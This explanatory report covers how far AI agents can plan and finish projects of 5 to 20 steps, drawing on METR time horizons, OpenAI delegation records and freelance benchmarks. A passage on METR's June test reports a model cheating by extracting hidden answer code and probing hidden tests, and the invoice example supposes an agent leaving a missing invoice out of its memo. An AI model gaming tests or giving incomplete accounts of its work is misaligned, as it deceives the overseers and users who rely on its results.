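# Giving AI agents projects of 5 to 20 steps: how much they can plan and finish alone, and how people review the work

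## What a project of 5 to 20 steps is, and who does what

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser or a spreadsheet program, reads the result and chooses again, until it stops and hands something back. A language model on its own only answers with text, and the person decides what to do next. Because an agent can keep working, people can give it a whole project instead of one question. A project, such as "Compare our suppliers and tell me which to keep", has one goal and several steps. A step is a piece of the work with its own result that somebody can check, such as "clean the data".

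A project of 5 to 20 steps is too long for anyone to watch every move, but short enough that people are tempted to hand it over and look only at the end. Like a manager, whoever delegates one has to work out whether the agent can finish it and how to tell whether it was done well.

Chatbots and agents overlap in practice. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied usage records of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. They counted turns, each of which is one request plus everything the agent does in response. In the week before June 11, 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The important distinction for delegation is whether the person gets advice or finished work, and most Codex users ask for work, such as fixing a bug, drafting a document or analyzing data.

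### The loop, and an example

A language model can only write text, so it needs software around it, called the harness, to turn that text into action. The harness supplies the model's tools, memory, permissions and instructions. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as to list a folder or run a calculation, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The harness also sets limits, such as which folders the agent may read, whether it may send e-mail and how long it may run. The same model can do noticeably better or worse in a different harness, so a claim about what a model can do on a project is nearly always a claim about the model and its harness together.

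Take a company that buys packaging from four suppliers. Each sends one invoice a month, which makes 48 in a year, and the finance manager wants to know whom to buy from next year. The company is imaginary and the minutes are round guesses, but a skilled person might do the job in 12 steps and 4 hours:

| Step | Result that someone can check | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect the invoices | A complete list of files | 15 min |
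| 2. Copy out items, quantities and prices | One table of all invoice lines | 60 min |
| 3. Compare the table with the invoice totals | A list of mismatches, corrected | 15 min |
| 4. Remove duplicates and credit notes | A clean table | 15 min |
| 5. Match items that suppliers name differently | A list of equivalent items | 25 min |
| 6. Convert to common units | Prices per single box or roll | 15 min |
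| 7. Add delivery charges and discounts | The price the company really paid | 15 min |
| 8. Average the prices by supplier | A price table | 15 min |
| 9. Trace price changes over the year | A month-by-month chart | 15 min |
| 10. Compare suppliers on shared items | A ranking for each item | 15 min |
| 11. Estimate the saving from switching | A yearly sum, with assumptions | 15 min |
| 12. Write the recommendation | A one-page memo | 20 min |

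An agent given this goal first makes a plan, an ordered list of steps for reaching it. The agent may write the plan out or leave it implicit in its actions. Then it acts, for example by listing the files in the invoice folder. It observes that the folder holds 47 files instead of 48, and that nine of them are scanned images with no machine-readable text. The agent then revises the plan to add text recognition for the nine scans. It can search the mailbox for the missing invoice, ask the manager, or carry on without it. If it carries on, it may or may not mention the gap in the memo.

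That last choice could decide the project's outcome, and nothing in the loop forces the agent to ask about the missing invoice. If the invoice is from December, and the cheapest supplier raised its prices that month, the memo recommends the wrong company even though its arithmetic is correct.

The loop then repeats, dozens or hundreds of times, before the memo is finished. Step 2 alone may take many tool calls. The agent might open a file, write a small program to extract the lines, notice that the program has read a postcode as a price, fix the program, and run it again.

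### Steps, human time and running time

People measure the length of a project by its number of steps, by how long it would take a person, or by the agent's running time and tool calls. A project can be long by one measure and short by another, and much of the confusion about what agents can do comes from quoting one measure as if it were another.

Steps are the natural unit for planning and checking a project, but their number is a poor measure of its size. If each step takes a person between 15 and 60 minutes, the smallest project in the range takes 1.25 hours and the largest takes 20 hours, or 16 times as long. The invoice project, with 12 steps averaging 20 minutes each, takes 4 hours, which is toward the lower end. The count also depends on who divides the work into steps. Merging steps 8, 9 and 10 into "analyze the prices" would reduce the invoice project to ten steps without changing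 the work.

Human time is how long a skilled person would need for the same task. It usually counts only hands-on work. When Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate it, for example, their instructions excluded waiting, approvals and the agent's own running time. Forecasters also use human time. The "time horizon" published by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, is the human time of tasks that an agent completes at a stated success rate. Human time is the best single number for comparing projects, but it doesn't measure how hard a project is for the agent. A person needs an hour to copy out 48 invoices, which a program can do in a few seconds. A warehouse worker may already know that one supplier's "B-40 carton" is another's "medium box", while an agent may have no way to find that out.

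Running time and tool calls measure the machine's activity. They are easy to record, which is probably why announcements cite them so often. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026, while employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of turns in an average day. That total can exceed 24 hours because heavy users run several agents at once and the count adds up their running times. It doesn't measure how much work the agents did. They may have done far more than a person would in 71 hours, or spent half the time making no progress.

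The number of sub-agents, which are further agents that some agents start to take on parts of a job, is also a poor measure of how many steps a project has. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports that coding agents created on average 6.69 sub-agents on easy tasks, 7.53 on medium ones and 15.84 on hard ones. But the increase on hard tasks came largely from LoopsBench, a benchmark with especially long tasks, which supplied 14.6% of the hard tasks and 62.9% of the sub-agents that worked on them. The number also varies by product. Codex generally kept its groups small, with average peaks between 1.21 and 3.00 sub-agents at a time, partly because its main agent did some of the work itself. The same invoice project might therefore involve one agent or eight, depending on which product the finance manager uses.

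When someone reports that an agent "worked for eight hours", then, the useful follow-up is how long a person would have needed.

### Who does what

The division of work has shifted quickly, at least among the people who build these systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how it changed at the company. Until 2023, staff wrote code and documents themselves. From 2023, they asked chatbots for short snippets and pasted the output into their editors. In 2025, agents began to edit whole files, and agents now run code and pass hours of work on to other agents. People's work has moved toward choosing the goal and judging the result, while agents carry out most of the steps in between.

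Codex records show how many ordinary users now give agents long tasks. Johnston and colleagues took a random 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners allow OpenAI to train on their data, and had a small model, gpt-5-mini, estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 35.4% of active users in the sample made at least one request estimated at an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. The share making at least one request of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6% over the same period. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), adds that 80.6% of sampled users made a request estimated at more than 30 minutes in May. The 4-hour invoice project falls between the one-hour and eight-hour marks, so between about a quarter and 70% of these users gave Codex at least one job of that size or larger that month.

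These numbers are shares of users who made such a request at least once, so someone who sends two hundred one-line fixes and one big project counts the same as someone who delegates big projects all day. They are also based only on what people asked for, so estimating success rates on delegated work requires other evidence.

The researchers tested the estimating model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. That is decent evidence that the model can tell a small job from a big one. But contest problems are short and self-contained, so the results are little evidence that it can tell a six-hour office project from a ten-hour one. OpenAI itself calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact". The upward trend is hard to doubt,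 since the eight-hour share rose about twelvefold in five months and a constant bias in the estimates would not produce that, but the exact figure of 25.6% is less reliable.

In the same data, the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to call for over an hour of human work. This fits the picture of people working at the start and end of a project. They hand over most of the work first and then come back with narrower corrections.

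Agents do most of the steps in a project that someone has delegated, but they do not yet do most of the work in most people's week. Fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of those on business accounts. About two-thirds of the business users of Codex never had two agents running at once in the week the researchers examined. Johnston and colleagues report that most users outside OpenAI still do most of the work directly. Inside OpenAI, where staff know the models well and face no usage limits, 28.6% of Codex users had five or more agents running at once at some point that week.

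For a finer account of who does what, there is a scale from 0 to 5 in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress, and it drew up the scale to rate how far AI automates each task in AI research. It carries over to other projects without much trouble:

| Level | What it means | In the invoice project |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not used | AI adds nothing | The analyst does all 12 steps |
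| 1. Marginal | AI is handy now and then, for lookups or polishing | A chatbot tidies the wording of the memo |
| 2. Assists | AI speeds up parts; the person drives and reviews everything | AI suggests formulas, and the analyst checks each one |
| 3. Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; the person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | An agent builds the table, the analyst reads it and then orders the next piece |
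| 4. Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; the person supervises, corrects and approves | The agent works through all 12 steps, and the manager answers questions and reviews the memo |
| 5. Autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | The agent runs the comparison each year and places the orders |

The jump from level 3 to level 4 matters most for delegation, because the agent takes over from the person in deciding what comes next. A person making those decisions at level 3 would probably notice the missing invoice along the way. At level 4 they would have to review the agent's work to find out that it was missing.

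In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, applied this scale to its own research and development and began publishing the result as an index. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, reports that as of August Claude "leads" 26% of that work, collaborates on more than 90% and is fully autonomous in none of it. The share Claude led was under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家, and 1% in March, according to the Reuters story. The 90% includes the 26%, so about two-thirds of the work is at level 3, and a person is still in charge of the plan most of the time, even at a company that builds agents.

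The sharp rise is partly due to the cutoff, since a task counts as led by Claude only if it reaches level 4. If many tasks were just below that level in February, a moderate improvement could have moved many of them past it at once. That would still be a real change in who runs the work, but it need not mean that Claude became 26 times as capable.

The ratings came largely from Claude. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal chat and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Using a separate judge helps a little, though two versions of one model may well share the same blind spots. A judge that works from documents could also easily give the agent too much credit,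 because the records are probably lopsided: everything an agent does is logged, but a researcher's decision over lunch to drop an experiment may not be recorded. Epoch AI calls ratings on its scale "quite subjective" even when people make them. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in outside evaluators, with access to its internal data, to monitor figures like these.

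## Estimating reach from tests of task length

Anthropic's ratings describe who runs the work at a single company, but someone about to hand over a project needs to know how big a job an agent can finish. The best-known estimate is METR's time horizon, which measures a job's size by how long it would take a person. Anyone who can guess that time for a project can, in principle, use a curve to estimate an agent's chance of success.

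### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR treats the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much, as the task's human time. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

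Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six to eight times each. A run ends when the agent hands in a result or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Every run counts as a pass or a fail.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls in an S-shape toward zero for very long ones. Its horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so the distance from one hour to two is the same as the distance from ten to twenty. Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a research note for METR, gives the formula, which simplifies to:

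chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. METR picks the h and β that best fit the model's passes and failures. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. It gives 80% when t equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth as long if β is 0.6.

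Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which led on this measure in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.6. Someone who needed the work to succeed four times in five should have planned for tasks of about one hour.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, though many people would want one. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the formula puts the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. That estimate is unreliable because it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR explains that actually measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result.

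### What the number does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 12 hours, not to how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

At task lengths near its 50% horizon, an agent often succeeds every time on some tasks and fails every time on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined repeated runs across 228 METR tasks and 26 models, and found that 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, meaning all passes or all failures. About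 60% would have been unanimous if the runs were independent and METR's curve were right. The 50% therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about which kind of task one has. Running the same agent again after a failure is less promising than the percentage suggests, but a small trial on the real material can be quite informative.

The people METR times are also new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would need longer than an employee who already knows the project. An 8-hour horizon therefore covers less than a day of an experienced employee's work. METR's tasks are unusually tidy, in that they are self-contained, have clear success criteria, and involve little dealing with other people. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program checking it.

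By METR's definition, the later work in a long task depends on the earlier work, as when each repair to a program reveals a new fault. METR wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could do them at the same time.

### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a January 2026 revision that expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR says these changes probably arose because the new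 tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The revised set soon became too easy for the strongest agents. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the estimate literally. When an agent passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its limit is. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

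On November 20, 2026, METR responded with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results on a new, harder set of tasks. Some would take people far longer than anything in the old set. On tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks (optimization means improving something measurable, such as a program's speed), the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

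Going from one hour to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings. Over the 20 months from March 2025, that is one doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than the 3.6 months METR reports. The comparison is crude, because the two endpoints come from different task sets and METR fits its trend to many models. Even so, the old figure of seven months is out of date.

A project of 5 to 20 steps takes a person roughly 1 to 20 hours, by the estimate in section 1. In March 2025, nearly all of that range was beyond the best models' 50% horizon. The longest horizon METR now reports covers the whole range, at least for work that resembles METR's checkable tasks.

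### Tasks that call for judgment

Much delegated work produces results that a program can't score. METR's November tests included some tasks of this kind, chosen because they bear on automating AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them.

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful. The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is a competent attempt and "useful" means that METR would want to run the evaluation. Either way, the models have improved, but someone who delegated this work today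 would still have to read every design and might keep none of them.

In the other task, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people. The arguments probably came from a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, which METR (2026) had used in September to test Opus 5.5. Models that judge arguments less well than people do may also be unreliable reviewers of the reasoning in a recommendation memo, whether they or another model wrote it.

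Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but how fast it is happening is less clear. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Without a clear pass or fail, researchers can't fit the logistic curve they need to estimate a time horizon in hours.

METR's earlier test of Mythos 5 gives some idea of what these failures look like. The model occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, it also made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. Junior staff make both kinds of mistake, and neither kind would make a program crash.

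### How far to trust the numbers

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. In the January 2026 task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest had estimated times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole set had a time that came from an expert. Few tasks are timed mostly because timing people is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

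The times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. So the tasks METR lists as the longest are probably shorter than listed, on average, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank near the top. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though Barry can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

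*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages human times over successful attempts only, and accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, for example, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler names one bias that could still alter the trend, which is that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks. The data needed to check this are not public.

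The choice of curve also matters, especially for the 80% horizon, the figure a cautious delegator would most like to use. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When Barry changed the data so that the model passed everything under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The 50% horizon fell despite the better results because removing the failures on short tasks let the curve fall more steeply. METR (2026) had conceded in January that its 80% horizons are not fully independent of its 50% horizons, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can't fit its top and bottom separately. Barry's alternative curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by as much as 100%. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, goes further and calls the 80% horizons "an order of magnitude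 off".

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption behind METR's curve that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They used item-response theory, a statistical method behind many school tests that estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. They found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but that the assumption holds fairly well outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's type of curve did.

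That correction changes little for someone choosing an agent today, because the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. A side finding of the new analysis may be more useful. METR's horizons line up almost perfectly with the new analysis's plain ability scores, and more closely than its own horizons do. So METR's horizons rank models well even where the hours attached to them are doubtful. The new analysis also notes that the relation between time and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than 30 hours, the longest in the set.

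Barry considers the selection of tasks the largest uncertainty. About 15% of the tasks in the January set are public. Leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because the model had scored high on a handful of machine-learning tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and Barry guesses that the model is simply good at that kind of problem. If five or so tasks can move the result by 40%, the difference between a horizon of 10 hours and one of 13 is a poor reason to choose one agent over another.

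A model's measured horizon depends partly on the software used to run the tests. When METR moved the same tasks from its own software to another system, its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, while its estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9 minutes to 6. Chance explains part of these changes, but GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, scored significantly better on the old system.

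Token budgets matter for a similar reason. An agent that runs out of tokens while it is still debugging fails the task, even if another hour would have been enough. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. A company that caps spending on each job may allow far fewer, and the published horizon then overstates what its agent can do. A bigger budget could help an agent that was making progress when it hit the limit, but would only raise the bill for one that kept repeating the same failed steps. Horizons for two agents are comparable only when both had enough tokens to finish, and a buyer who sets a tight cap should test the agent under that cap.

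When METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used tricks in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR found that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such runs. Anyone who delegates a project and checks it with an automatic test faces the same problem on a smaller scale, usually without human reviewers like METR's.

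### Placing the invoice project on the curve

The finance manager's supplier comparison would take a person about 4 hours. The table applies METR's formula to that task and to the two ends of the range for projects of 5 to 20 steps. The middle column is for a model with a 27-hour horizon and assumes that its curve is as steep as Opus 4.6's. The last column uses a steepness (β) of 1, close to what Opus 4.6's curve would have had without its failures on very short tasks.

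| Human time of the project | 12-hour horizon, β = 0.6 | 27-hour horizon, β = 0.6 | 27-hour horizon, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 hours | 80% | 86% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 76% | 87% |
| 20 hours | 42% | 54% | 57% |

As a first guess, one of the best current agents would have between a 75% and 90% chance of finishing the invoice project. For the model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 80% horizon is 2.7 hours if β is 0.6, which is shorter than the project, and 6.75 hours if β is 1, which is comfortably longer.

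Errors in the hours change the guess fairly little, because the curve is shallow. If the 27 hours were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the 76% in the middle column would become 66% or 84%. If the manager had underestimated the work and a person would need 8 hours, it would become 67%.

The estimate is more sensitive to the kind of work involved. By METR's definition, the hour of copying in step 2 is a 75-second job done 48 times, so the project counts as shorter than its 4 hours. Matching the item names in step 5 makes it count as longer. That step takes 25 minutes for someone who knows the products, but METR uses the time a freelancer would take, and a freelancer might need half a day and several phone calls.

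The curve also comes from software work, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all the tasks that people pay for. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of whether AI succeeds, over a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If office work is like that, cutting the invoice project down to two hours would not make it much safer. The manager would then learn more from reports that OpenAI's models do worse on jobs assigned by OpenAI employees than on METR's original tasks.

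Finally, a METR task includes everything needed to solve it, and a program checks the answer. The manager's folder has only 47 of the 48 invoices, and no program will check whether the memo accounts for all of them.

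## Estimating reach from work people really delegate

Real assignments often come with missing files and incomplete requirements, so records of them are a useful check on METR's curve. OpenAI has published the most detailed records, which cover jobs its own researchers gave to agents. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, covers a wider range of occupations. In both, agents succeed much less often than METR's curve would predict for work of similar length, and people disagree about why.

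### OpenAI's record of its own researchers

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) described how the company's researchers had used coding agents since January. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and had an AI agent classify the sessions by outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over six months, more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours involved at least one intervention, meaning a correction, an answer or a new instruction while the agent was working.

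A second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed on November 18. It estimated how often agents succeeded with no intervention at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Human time of the task | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
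| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were finishing the longer tasks alone more often than they had finished the shorter ones in March.

If 35% of tasks succeeded unaided, the other 65% either failed or succeeded with help. If half of all successes needed help, for example, 70% of the tasks succeeded and 30% failed. This split is only an illustration, because OpenAI's "over half" comes from an earlier period and an older method. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", but OpenAI reported that 25% succeeded without intervention, so the other 75% includes any tasks that a researcher helped to finish.

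The 46% covers only tasks of 2 to 4 hours that researchers chose to delegate. It doesn't mean that agents can do nearly half of all research tasks of that length, though the headline of The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) could suggest so. People probably delegate less of the work they expect an agent to get wrong. High-level planning, for example, was still a minimal share of what agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers in August.

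The classification has weaknesses too. In the September charts, OpenAI left out every session whose outcome was uncertain. This could have raised the success rates if results that are hard to judge are also more often bad. It could also have lowered them, because a satisfied researcher may take the result and leave without comment, while a dissatisfied one writes a complaint that the classifier can read.

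OpenAI changed its method before the November report, so the figures in the two reports don't form a single series. It also warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents between March and October. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' improvement if researchers handed over harder jobs as the agents got better, and overstates it if they learned which jobs suit an agent. Learning what to hand over is part of the skill of delegating, so that second effect is a real gain for a delegator, but a newcomer probably won't match the October figures in the first week.

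### The kind of work matters more than the hours

Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce models) for problems. They succeeded on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, which means running a finished model and delivering its answers to users.

The difference of 54 percentage points is about five times the difference between the two time bands in October. Task length may explain part of it, if a typical monitoring task is shorter than a typical coding task, but the kind of work is probably also a reason. Monitoring a run means comparing its measurements with what they should look like and raising an alarm if they differ. Serving code has to be correct and fast, and fit a large system whose rules the agent may only partly know.

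OpenAI's staff also report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the pattern, because anyone can see that a fix worked when the experiment runs.

In the September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition covers "well-defined" tasks "under human direction", so a person specifies the work carefully and monitors the agent. This largely explains how OpenAI could announce that result when the unaided success rate on tasks of 4 to 8 hours was 35%.

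Such an agent can still be worth a lot. In a survey that OpenAI reported in November, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the researchers valued the agents highly even though they saw them fail at long tasks every week.

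### Freelance projects that people judge

AI researchers know more about agents than most people who delegate, and much of their work is code. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index to measure how far progress on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks carries over to paid work in many sectors. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 verified freelancers. Each project includes a result produced by a paid professional. Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, compare the agent's result with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

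The average project is worth $600, which would be 10 to 20 hours of work at $30 to $60 an hour, although a few expensive projects may pull the average up. A typical project in the index is probably larger than the 4-hour invoice project but within 5 to 20 steps.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, about 38 projects. The July results also used a stronger harness, so the model may not account for all of the increase. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, which would be 99 projects. The same table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

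On whole projects that people judge, the choice of agent can double the chance of success. A year ago it was reasonable to expect an agent to fail nearly every time, but the best one now does acceptable professional work on two projects in five.

The standard is demanding for internal work. A finance manager can accept a plain memo if the numbers are right, while a client who pays for an animation wants it to look professional. Fable 5.2 fell short on 59% of projects, and some of those results may have been usable drafts. But a person who compares whole results will also catch problems that a test program misses, such as a missing file or an answer to a slightly different question.

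### How far real work falls below the tests

METR's formula makes it possible to turn OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons. The calculation below takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two time bands and finds the curve that passes through both rates:

| Horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks, unaided | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
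| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 50% horizon is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report for the best public models on METR's checkable tasks. The 80% horizons are much less reliable, because agents' success rates were far below 80% in both bands and the curve has to be extrapolated a long way. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly change.

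In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that tests badly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam compared the companies' figures with METR-style horizons converted from Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores, not with METR's measurements directly. The ECI combines results on many benchmarks into one score. For models matched to those each company used, the converted 80% horizon is 33 times the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one in Google's.

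Naam also estimated that the frontier horizon across all companies was 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes in the table, so Naam's reading of OpenAI's data looks reasonable.

Google's account is similar. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its strongest models, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components are being automated, but humans remain involved. Two companies with different models both arrived at about ten minutes, which is some evidence that the low figure isn't a quirk of OpenAI's classifier. That evidence is weaker because Google had, as Naam puts it, been starting to emulate OpenAI's way of reporting.

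Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend. The table supports this at 80% success, where the horizon grew by about 30% between March and October. Horizons that double every 3.6 months, as METR's do, would nearly quadruple in that time. At 50% success, OpenAI's horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, which is slower than METR's trend but not dramatically slower. Agents have become much more likely to finish a long task alone, but the length of task that people can confidently hand over may have barely grown.

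### Explanations for the gap

Naam's article lists three objections from readers: that ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some delegated tasks are impossible. Each has some merit, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much.

The conversion from ECI seems to inflate the gap. Naam's 26.7 hours is an 80% horizon for September, yet it almost equals the longest *50%* horizon that METR measured in November. With the curves from the last section, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of between 2.7 and 6.75 hours. That is 14 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, instead of 133 times. If the conversion exaggerates the horizons of OpenAI's own models by as much, the ratio of 33 shrinks to between 3 and 8. The shapes of these curves are uncertain, so the correction can't give a precise ratio, but it does show that a large part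 of the headline number comes from the choice of measure.

Differences between companies explain why the ratios for the frontier are about four times as large as those for matched models. The matched ratios already compare each company's work with its own models, so these differences can't explain them.

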